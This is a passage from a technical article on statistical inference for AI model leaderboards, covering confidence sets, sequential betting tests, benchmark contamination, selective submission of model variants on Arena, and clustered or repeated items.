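These results do not mean that the top 30 entries are all tied. If each of 30 entries led the next by one task, no neighbours would be separable, but the first would lead the last by 29 tasks. If 61 tasks were solved by only one of those two, the first would have solved 45 of them and the last 16, which is strong evidence that the first is better. *Coding Agents Have Converged* points out that even two entries in the same tier may differ significantly in a direct test.

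The same test works well where models differ more. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, the top 24 entries score from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the test separates 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs.

Models are harder to separate when a leaderboard publishes only totals, because readers cannot pair the results task by task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) finds that the published counts of two coding benchmarks, SWE-Milestone and SlopCodeBench, cannot separate any two of their top five models. Some of these pairs might separate if the results on each task were available. On its own benchmark, BOBA separates 26 of the 45 pairs among ten models. These include all nine pairs involving the leader, with p-values of at most 0.036. A Bonferroni correction for those nine comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.0056, and the largest p-value would not meet it unless the p-values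 already allow for multiple comparisons.

Kotawala asks a different question about each pair: whether the benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of the observed size reliably. For an observed gap δ, with σ the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of significance at the 5% level is

N* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)².

The resolution ratio q is the actual number of items divided by N*. A pair counts as resolved if q is at least 1, which requires a lead of at least 2.80 standard errors. On the invented leaderboard, A leads D by 3.0 standard errors, so q is 1.15 and the pair is resolved. C's lead of 2.3 standard errors over D is significant in a single test, but q is 0.67, so the pair is unresolved. For A and B, q is about 0.01, and resolving their gap of 0.6 points would take roughly 44,000 items.

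Kotawala applied this to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found 11 of the 40 pairwise comparisons unresolved. These included all seven with a gap of two points or less, while every gap of more than five points was resolved. Correcting for 40 comparisons raised the unresolved count to 14. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved despite the benchmark's 12,032 questions. Using a threshold that accounts for continuous checking of the results raised that to five.

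Treating the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters raised the number of unresolved pairs to six. The fourth and fifth models differ by 6.61 points, which 432 independent questions would be enough to resolve. But most of that gap comes from particular subjects, and accounting for this raises the number of questions needed to 13,621. Other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine pairs unresolved. Clustering therefore does not always make the leaders easier to separate, although it seemed to on SWE-bench Verified.

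The ratio q contains no more information about a pair of models than the pair's t statistic, and Kotawala stresses that a value below 1 does not mean the two models are equal. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions, two models differ by 0.46 points, and q is about one half. The usual large-sample test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054, so a leaderboard using a 0.05 threshold could call this pair different or tied depending on the test.

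### Ties with other causes

Errors in the answer key can also make models statistically indistinguishable. *SALUS* (2026) examines BIRD, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries, and estimates that 37% of its labels are wrong. It finds that, at this error rate, accuracy gaps below 5.09 points are not significant and the top system cannot be reliably separated from the next 20. Adding items would not solve this if errors in the new labels favoured the same systems.

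*SALUS* also finds that systems it could not separate on the public questions kept their order on the hidden test questions more often than expected by chance. It takes this as a possible sign that both sets share the same labelling errors. Real differences too small for the statistical test to detect would produce the same pattern.

The largest tie on record is based on how small the differences between models are, without accounting for sampling error. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) describe the top 50 models on Arena as "statistically indistinguishable" because the win probability between any two of them is at most 0.53. About 1,070 direct votes would be enough for a win rate of 53% to differ significantly from 50%.

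The figure of 0.53 is also inconsistent with the formula in the same paper. Moondra and colleagues cite a gap of 50 points between the first and fiftieth models on Arena's site. On their scale, the win probability for that gap is 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or 0.57, while 0.53 corresponds to a gap of only 21 points. In the sample output of LMArena's code, the top model's interval extends about 6.5 points on either side, which implies a standard error of 3.3 points. If the fiftieth model's score were as precise and the errors nearly independent, a gap of 50 points would be almost 11 standard errors. The votes could then easily separate the two models, even though users would prefer the better one in only 57 of 100 decisive comparisons.

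Moondra and colleagues' main finding suggests why the overall margins are small. They analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages and fitted separate rankings for different groups of votes. The gaps between models were far wider in rankings for one language or language family than in the overall ranking. Grok-4, one of the top five overall, came last for Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of this spread must be noise, because groups needed only 50 votes to be included, too few to rank 52 models reliably. But the spread was much larger than in randomly formed groups, so opposing preferences probably cancel out in the overall scores. Two models that are nearly tied on the main leaderboard can be far apart for people who write in a particular language.

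## Repeated looks, changing entrants and related items

The coverage results so far apply when an analyst computes the top group once, for a list of models fixed in advance, from items drawn independently. Most leaderboards violate at least one of these conditions. Organisers watch results as they arrive, developers keep submitting models, and benchmark questions often share a passage or a template.

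### Looking more than once

Each time an analyst tests accumulating data, there is another chance of finding a false difference. If two equally good models are compared at the 5% level at equally spaced points, the chance of finding a significant difference at least once is about 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 32% with 50. An organiser who kept adding items and testing forever would be certain to find one eventually. With two models, the model confidence set is the same test, so it wrongly excludes one of them just as often.

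Khosravi and Huo measured the effect on rank sets by simulating six models answering 2,000 items and recomputing the sets at 200 equally spaced looks. They repeated this 5,000 times. They built the fixed-sample sets from pairwise tests with Holm's correction at a nominal error rate of 5%. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one look produced a false statement.

| True scores | Exact test | z-test | Sequential method |
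|---|---|---|---|
| All six models tied | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Ties for first and third place | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
| No exact ties, some gaps of 0.4 points | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

With six tied models and a single planned look, the same fixed-sample methods erred in only 3.3% and 3.6% of runs. When all six models are tied, any false statement ranks one of them below another and so removes it from the group of models that could be first. With repeated looks, the group therefore contained all six models at every look in only 70% of runs with the exact test and 49% with the z-test.

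Khosravi and Huo attribute the inflation to monitoring alone, because both tests were valid at a single look after 2,000 items. But the first of the 200 repeated looks came after only ten items, when the z-test's normal approximation is poor. The exact test doesn't use that approximation, so its 30% is a better measure of the harm from repeated looks.

Repeated looks did much less harm on real results, where few models are exactly tied. Khosravi and Huo revealed the items of six benchmarks in 50 random orders and treated the ranking on the full benchmark as the truth. For the 20 highest-scoring models, fixed-sample sets checked repeatedly as items were revealed produced a false statement in at most 4% of orders, excluding one test unsuited to fractional scores.

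If an organiser commits to publishing only the result on all 500 items, staff can check the standings every day without affecting the published set's coverage. The coverage guarantee fails if the standings influence when the evaluation stops, or if readers treat every interim table as a 95% confidence set.

### A bet on one pair of models

Sequential methods replace the t statistic with a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the analyst checks it. One such measure is the money held by a gambler who bets against the claim that A is no better than D. The gambler starts with one unit and bets a fixed fraction λ of the current total on A for each item. The total is multiplied by 1 + λ if only A passes, multiplied by 1 − λ if only D passes, and unchanged if both pass or both fail.

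If A is no better than D, each bet is fair or unfavourable to the gambler. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 20 units to 1/20, or 5%. An analyst can therefore check after every item and reject the claim that A is no better than D as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The wealth is an e-process, which means that if the claim is true, its expected value is at most one whenever the analyst stops.

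The best stake depends on the unknown gap between the models, so Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. On the invented leaderboard, A passes about 66 items that D fails, and D passes about 36 that A fails. The five gamblers end with 2.4, 5.0, 17.8, 79 and 6.1 units. Their average of 22 is enough to conclude that A is better than D if this was the only comparison.

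Four models form 12 ordered pairs, so a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 12 × 20 = 240. D therefore stays in the top group, although the single-look methods with a joint critical value removed it.

Khosravi and Huo use a somewhat sharper correction. They list every possible ordering of the models, including ties, and discard an ordering once the average wealth of the gamblers betting against its claims reaches 20. The true ordering is never discarded during the evaluation with probability at least 95%, because an average of e-processes is itself an e-process, even when the models answer the same items. A model's rank set consists of its ranks in the remaining orderings. With probability at least 95%, the set of models whose rank sets include 1 therefore contains all of M* at every look simultaneously. Three models have 13 possible orderings and eight have 545,835, so larger leaderboards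 need a shortcut or an integer program.

### Sequential model confidence sets and battles

Arnold and colleagues extend the model confidence set in the same way. Their requirement is

P(M*ₜ ⊆ Gₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − α,

where Gₜ is the set after t observations and M*ₜ contains the models that are best at that time. The phrase "for every t" stands inside the probability. A procedure that covered M*ₜ 95% of the time at each t separately could still be wrong at some point in most evaluations.

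The sets combine betting processes for pairs of models using the closure method. Their coverage holds for any number of observations, without a bootstrap, provided the loss differences have known limits on their size or spread. Pass/fail items meet this condition.

When performance changes over time, "best" can have three meanings, so the subscript on M*ₜ matters. The best model can be one expected to do at least as well as every rival (1) on each occasion, (2) on average up to every point in time, or (3) on average up to today. In one of Arnold and colleagues' simulations, a forecaster is ideal from Monday to Saturday but slightly worse than some rivals on Sundays, so it meets the second definition but not the first. In another, a worsening forecaster has the best average until day 153, a constantly biased one has it from then until day 549, and an improving one has it after that. Under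 the third definition, a model can leave the confidence set and later return. The three definitions agree when the items are independent and come from one population, and the models do not change.

Some leaderboards, such as Arena, collect votes on battles between two models instead of scoring models on common items. Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, run a separate betting process for each pair of models. Their method, SERPANT, uses past results to choose the next pair, tournament-style, so that votes go to undecided comparisons. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for such adaptive choices. According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT tests each ordered pair at the Bonferroni level, so with 20 models (380 ordered pairs) and a 5% error rate, the wealth in a betting process has to reach 380 × 20 = 7,600. SERPANT also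 infers that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C, which is valid only if people's preferences are transitive.

### The cost in power

Being able to look at any time requires more items. If A kept its six-point lead over D on the invented leaderboard, the single critical value of 2.57 would remove D at one planned look after about 370 items, whereas the average gambler's wealth would take about 800 items to reach 240. With 20 models and a threshold of 7,600, it would take about 1,200. Extra competitors increase the number of items only moderately because the wealth grows exponentially, so the number needed depends on the logarithm of the threshold.

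Khosravi and Huo report a smaller loss of power because they count all pairs of models, many of which are far apart. In a simulation with 13 true differences among six models, fixed-sample tests found an average of 12.98 after 2,000 items, and the sequential method found 12.79. On the real benchmarks, after a quarter of the items, fixed-sample methods found up to eight percentage points more of the true differences among the top 20 models than the sequential method did. After half the items, the sequential method matched or beat the best fixed-sample method on five of the six benchmarks.

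The methods tied at the halfway point partly because they had all found very little. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam with 1,172 questions, neither the sequential method nor the fixed-sample ones had found more than about 1% of the differences among the top 20 models. A top group reported at that point would have contained nearly all 20.

Because the gamblers' stakes are fixed, there are also some gaps they can't detect, however many items they see. If a pair's true gap is less than about 1.5% of the rate at which the two models disagree, all five gamblers lose money in the long run. For models that disagree on 20% of items, this applies to gaps below 0.3 percentage points. The model confidence set would detect such a gap on a large enough benchmark.

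In return, an evaluation can stop testing each model as soon as the question about that model is settled. Khosravi and Huo determined whether each of 395 models was in the top three on MMLU with 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far below the top. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, it took 31%.

### Adding a model and recomputing

When a new model joins the leaderboard, M* becomes the best of the longer list. A confidence set recomputed with a critical value for that list has its usual coverage of the new M*, as long as the developer built the model without using the benchmark's items.

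Each published set has its own 5% chance of error, but the chance that at least one set in the series is wrong grows with every update, though slowly when all the updates use the same items. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee does not cover models added later, because a new model changes the list of possible orderings. They mention dividing the error rate in advance among future entrants as one remedy.

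The single critical value can easily do this when the set of items is fixed. An organiser who expects at most ten models can use the Bonferroni value for ten from the first day, which is 3.26 standard errors, or 6.5 points on the invented leaderboard. A wrong removal at any date would then require an error of that size in one of the same 90 comparisons, whichever models are listed. The probability that all the published sets are right is therefore at least 95%, but D stays in the set from the start.

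Models are also removed from leaderboards. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million battles on Arena and found that 205 of 243 public models had practically stopped receiving battles, although the site listed only 47 as retired. On a fixed benchmark, removing a model changes only the set of models from which the best is chosen. Arena's scores also depend on which models were compared with each other, and Singh and colleagues argue that removals can make the scores unreliable when the remaining comparisons no longer connect the models well.

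### Tuning models on the benchmark

When a developer trains a model on the benchmark's own items, the confidence set loses its coverage for the population those items represent. The model's score exceeds its expected score on new items, and the standard error does not include that excess. Suppose A and B are equally good on new items, but training on leaked items adds eight points to B's score. Eight points is four standard errors on the invented leaderboard, so a rule with a threshold of 2.57 would wrongly remove A in about 92% of draws. A larger benchmark makes wrongful removal more likely, because the standard error shrinks while the excess stays the same.

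If a model is trained on *similar* data but the test items are new, its score is still an unbiased estimate of performance on items of that kind, and coverage for that population holds. Such training does change how far the result generalizes to other uses.

Singh and colleagues tested this with Arena data. They fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by an AI. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

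LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that Arena-Hard has no human votes, so the 112% figure is not a reliable measure of the effect on Arena itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the direction is still plausible because Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena.

### Submitting the best of many private variants

Before a release, some developers test several versions of a model on Arena and publish only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

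Choosing the variant with the highest score inflates that score, as happens with a leaderboard's winner, even when the variants are identical. With N equally good variants and independent errors, the expected excess is the standard error times the expected maximum of N standard normal values. This expected maximum is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that the two confidence intervals overlap, and the difference is only about one standard error. But picking the highest of several scores inflates the result even when the scores differ only by noise. Each score had a confidence interval of about 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points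 too high on average.

The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures cannot both be right for the same simulation, because adding variants cannot reduce the gain. LMArena says that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants, and puts the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the standard error is about six points, so the best of 50 variants would gain about 14 points by luck. For luck to add 100 points to the best of ten, the standard error would have to be about 65 points, so a gain that large would have to come mainly from real differences between the variants.

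Even a modest bias greatly reduces coverage. Suppose the leaderboard shows the best of 27 equally good variants and an equally good rival that was submitted once. A test at 1.96 standard errors should drop the rival in 2.5% of draws. The 26 hidden attempts raise this to about 24%, so the set contains both best models only about 76% of the time. Correcting for the number of listed models cannot fix this, because that number excludes the hidden attempts.

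Once the developer has picked a variant, scoring it only on new votes removes the bias and restores coverage. The developer may still have gained a real advantage by finding its best variant, and LMArena defends testing for that reason.

LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. It says the bias quickly goes to zero as votes accumulate. That is true of the bias in points, but if the score combines the old votes with the new ones, the interval also narrows. For the best of 27 models, the bias starts at 2.0 standard errors. Doubling the number of votes halves the bias in points but leaves it at 1.4 of the new, smaller standard errors. Reducing it to 0.2 would take 100 times the original votes, so discarding the votes used for selection is far more effective. A static benchmark would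 need new items instead of fresh votes.

| Change | Effect on the question | Coverage for the listed models |
|---|---|---|
| New model, set recomputed | Best of a longer list | Holds for each set, not for the whole series |
| Training on similar data | Unchanged for that kind of item; less informative about other tasks | Holds for that kind of item |
| Training on the test items | Unchanged | Fails for new items |
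| Best of many variants, scored on the votes that selected it | Unchanged | Fails |
| Best of many variants, scored on fresh votes | Compares each developer's chosen variant | Holds |

### Items that come in clusters

Five questions about the same passage carry less information than five questions about different passages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the same point about prompts generated from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect:

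DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of items per cluster and ρ the correlation between items in the same cluster. The correct standard error is about √DEFF times the one that assumes independence, and n items are worth only n/DEFF independent ones.

Suppose the invented leaderboard's 500 items are 100 passages with five questions each, and the paired differences have a correlation of 0.2 within a passage. Then DEFF is 1.8, the paired standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.7 points, and the 500 items give only as much precision as 278 independent items. With the single critical value, a model must trail by 6.9 points instead of 5.1 to leave the group, so D stays in it. An analyst who ignored the passages would remove D. If all four models were tied, ignoring the passages would also reduce coverage, and the group would contain all four in about 78% of draws instead of 95%.

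The correlation need not be known in advance. Miller computes the clustered standard error of a difference directly from the data. With dᵢ as the difference between two models' scores on item i and d̄ as the average difference,

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over clusters (Σ over items in the cluster (dᵢ − d̄))².

The deviations within a cluster are added before they are squared, so five deviations of +1 contribute 25 if they are all in one passage and 5 if they are in five separate passages.

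Miller reports how much larger the clustered standard error was for real scores on three benchmarks. The last two columns follow from those ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions | Actual coverage of an ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 70% |
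| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 93% |

DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in several languages. These ratios are for single scores. The ratio for a comparison between two models may be smaller, because the difficulty of a passage that is hard for every model cancels out of a paired difference. It has to be calculated for each pair.

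A bootstrap has to redraw whole clusters of related items, as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does. For a model confidence set when questions are grouped by passage, the analyst would redraw passages, keep every model's answers to all of a passage's questions together, and use clustered standard errors in the t statistics.

An alternative is a statistical model with a random effect for each cluster. Mandujano Reyes shows that this model agrees with Miller's formula when items are equally correlated in every cluster. The two can differ when some passages have nearly redundant questions and others do not, and Mandujano Reyes recommends comparing them as a check.

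### Variation between runs

Repeated answers to one question are a cluster too. Miller splits the variance of a model's average score into two parts:

Var = (variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n,

where K is the number of answers per question. More runs shrink only the second part. If questions range evenly from impossible to certain, the first part is 1/12 and the second 1/6. Four runs then halve the variance, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

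In the same example, treating the five answers to each of 500 questions as 2,500 independent observations gives a standard error of 1.0 point. The correct figure is 1.5, because answers to the same question are not independent. Averaging the answers to each question and treating the 500 averages as the data avoids this mistake.

The unit of counting can also change what a figure means. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's safety results for Claude 2, which report harmful output on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, so the count of prompts does not show what share of responses was harmful.

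### Small benchmarks

With few items, the standard error is unreliable even when the items are independent. *Position*, a paper on small benchmarks by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), reports simulations of 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval based on the normal approximation covered the true score 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse for smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals also covered the true score less than 95% of the time. Both methods give a zero-width interval for a model that passes every item, because its results don't vary.

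Two other intervals, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior, had coverage close to the nominal level for a single score. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate true score instead of the observed one. For clustered questions, Miller's correction did not fix the normal approximation's poor coverage when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The non-Bayesian methods also performed badly on small samples in paired comparisons.

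These simulations favour the Bayesian intervals somewhat, since they draw the true scores from the same prior that the intervals assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other priors and found that the Bayesian intervals' coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal approximation. Each interval concerns only one model or one pair of models, so the intervals do not adjust for multiple comparisons, which is a more serious limitation for leaderboards.

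The exact pairwise test with a Bonferroni correction keeps its coverage of M* at any benchmark size, but on a short benchmark it can remove only models that trail by a wide margin. With 50 items and seven models, the size of the Tau2 Airline leaderboard, there are 42 ordered pairs. The smallest lead that removes a model is then a rival winning ten disagreements and losing none, which is a gap of 20 points.

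### Averages over a few tasks

Many leaderboards average the scores from several benchmarks. With six tasks of 5,000 items each, the sampling error from items is tiny. But if the claim is about tasks in general, the sample is only six tasks. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of four points, the standard error of the average gap is 4/√6 = 1.6 points, however many items each task has. An interval of ±1.96 estimated standard errors covers the true average gap only about 89% of the time, because six tasks give a poor estimate of the spread.

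Someone choosing a model for one new task may care less about the average than about how the model will rank there. Neuhof and Benjamini construct a prediction interval for that rank:

1. For each of the N observed tasks, compute a confidence interval for the model's true rank, with error rate α₁.
2. Sort the N lower ends and, separately, the N upper ends.
3. For an additional error rate α₂, take the lower end in position (N + 1)α₂/2, rounded down, and the upper end in position (N + 1)(1 − α₂/2), rounded up.

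With 19 tasks and α₂ = 10%, the interval runs from the lowest of the lower ends to the highest of the upper ends. If the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its lower end is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions among the lower ends. The chance that it is the lowest is therefore at most 5%, and so is the chance that the new task's upper end is the highest. These two chances and the error from step 1 add up to at most α₁ + α₂, so the interval contains the model's true rank on the new task with probability at least 1 − α₁ − α₂.

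A high confidence level requires many tasks, because the method gives an informative interval only if α₂ is at least 2/(N + 1), where N is the number of tasks. With six tasks, α₂ must be at least 29%, so the guarantee cannot exceed 71%. A 95% guarantee with α₁ = 1% requires at least 49 tasks. For TabArena, which compares 44 models on 51 datasets of tabular data, Neuhof and Benjamini chose α₁ = 5% and α₂ = 50%, which gives a guarantee of 45%.

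Adding tasks narrows an interval for average performance, but these prediction intervals do not shrink towards a single rank because they reflect how much the tasks differ. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the width of the prediction intervals stayed about the same as tasks were added.

The intervals also do not yield a top group with the stated coverage, because the guarantee holds for a model chosen before the new task, and the best model on that task is known only afterwards. With M models, the chance that the winner's interval misses its rank could be up to M times the error rate for one model. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that covering each model separately does not support selection after ranking.

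The assumption about new tasks is also hard to meet. Organisers choose tasks for their difficulty, fame or ease of scoring, and a company's own task may differ from them in ways that no interval calculated from the leaderboard can account for.

### When the items are the whole population

Some readers care only about the exact items on the benchmark. For them, a complete evaluation has no sampling error if each model gives one fixed answer to each item. On the invented leaderboard, A passed 360 of the 500 items and B passed 357, so A is the best model on those items and the correct top group is {A}. Coverage is 100%, and these readers don't need a confidence set.

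Uncertainty remains while the evaluation is incomplete. Khosravi and Huo allow for this by revealing the items in random order, so that coverage refers to repeated draws of the order. They adjust their bets for the number of items left, since a large lead is almost safe when few items remain. Methods that treat the items as a sample do not use this information. After all 14,042 MMLU questions, these methods had separated only 55% to 58% of the pairs among the top 20 models, even though the ranking on those questions was known exactly. The remaining caution is appropriate because these methods are used to infer how the models would rank on new items.

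If models answer differently from run to run, the true score on a fixed benchmark is the expected score over runs, and coverage is defined over repeated runs on the same items. This variation can change the ranking. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports running each of ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In nine of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the ranking on all 20 combined, and every reversal involved the same three closely matched models.

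Gao and colleagues also use betting, but each round is a complete run of the benchmark. They divide the items into blocks, for example one per conversation, and allow any dependence within a block. They make the stake on each block proportional to its share of the benchmark, because disproportionate stakes could create false evidence of an overall lead when two models are equal on average but one is much better on some blocks and worse on others. On GSM8K, their method separated 41 of the 45 model pairs after two runs.

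The results do not extend to unseen items, and they depend on the runs being independent. Runs with different random seeds may still be dependent if they share a cache, a provider's server state or the same source of randomness in an AI judge.
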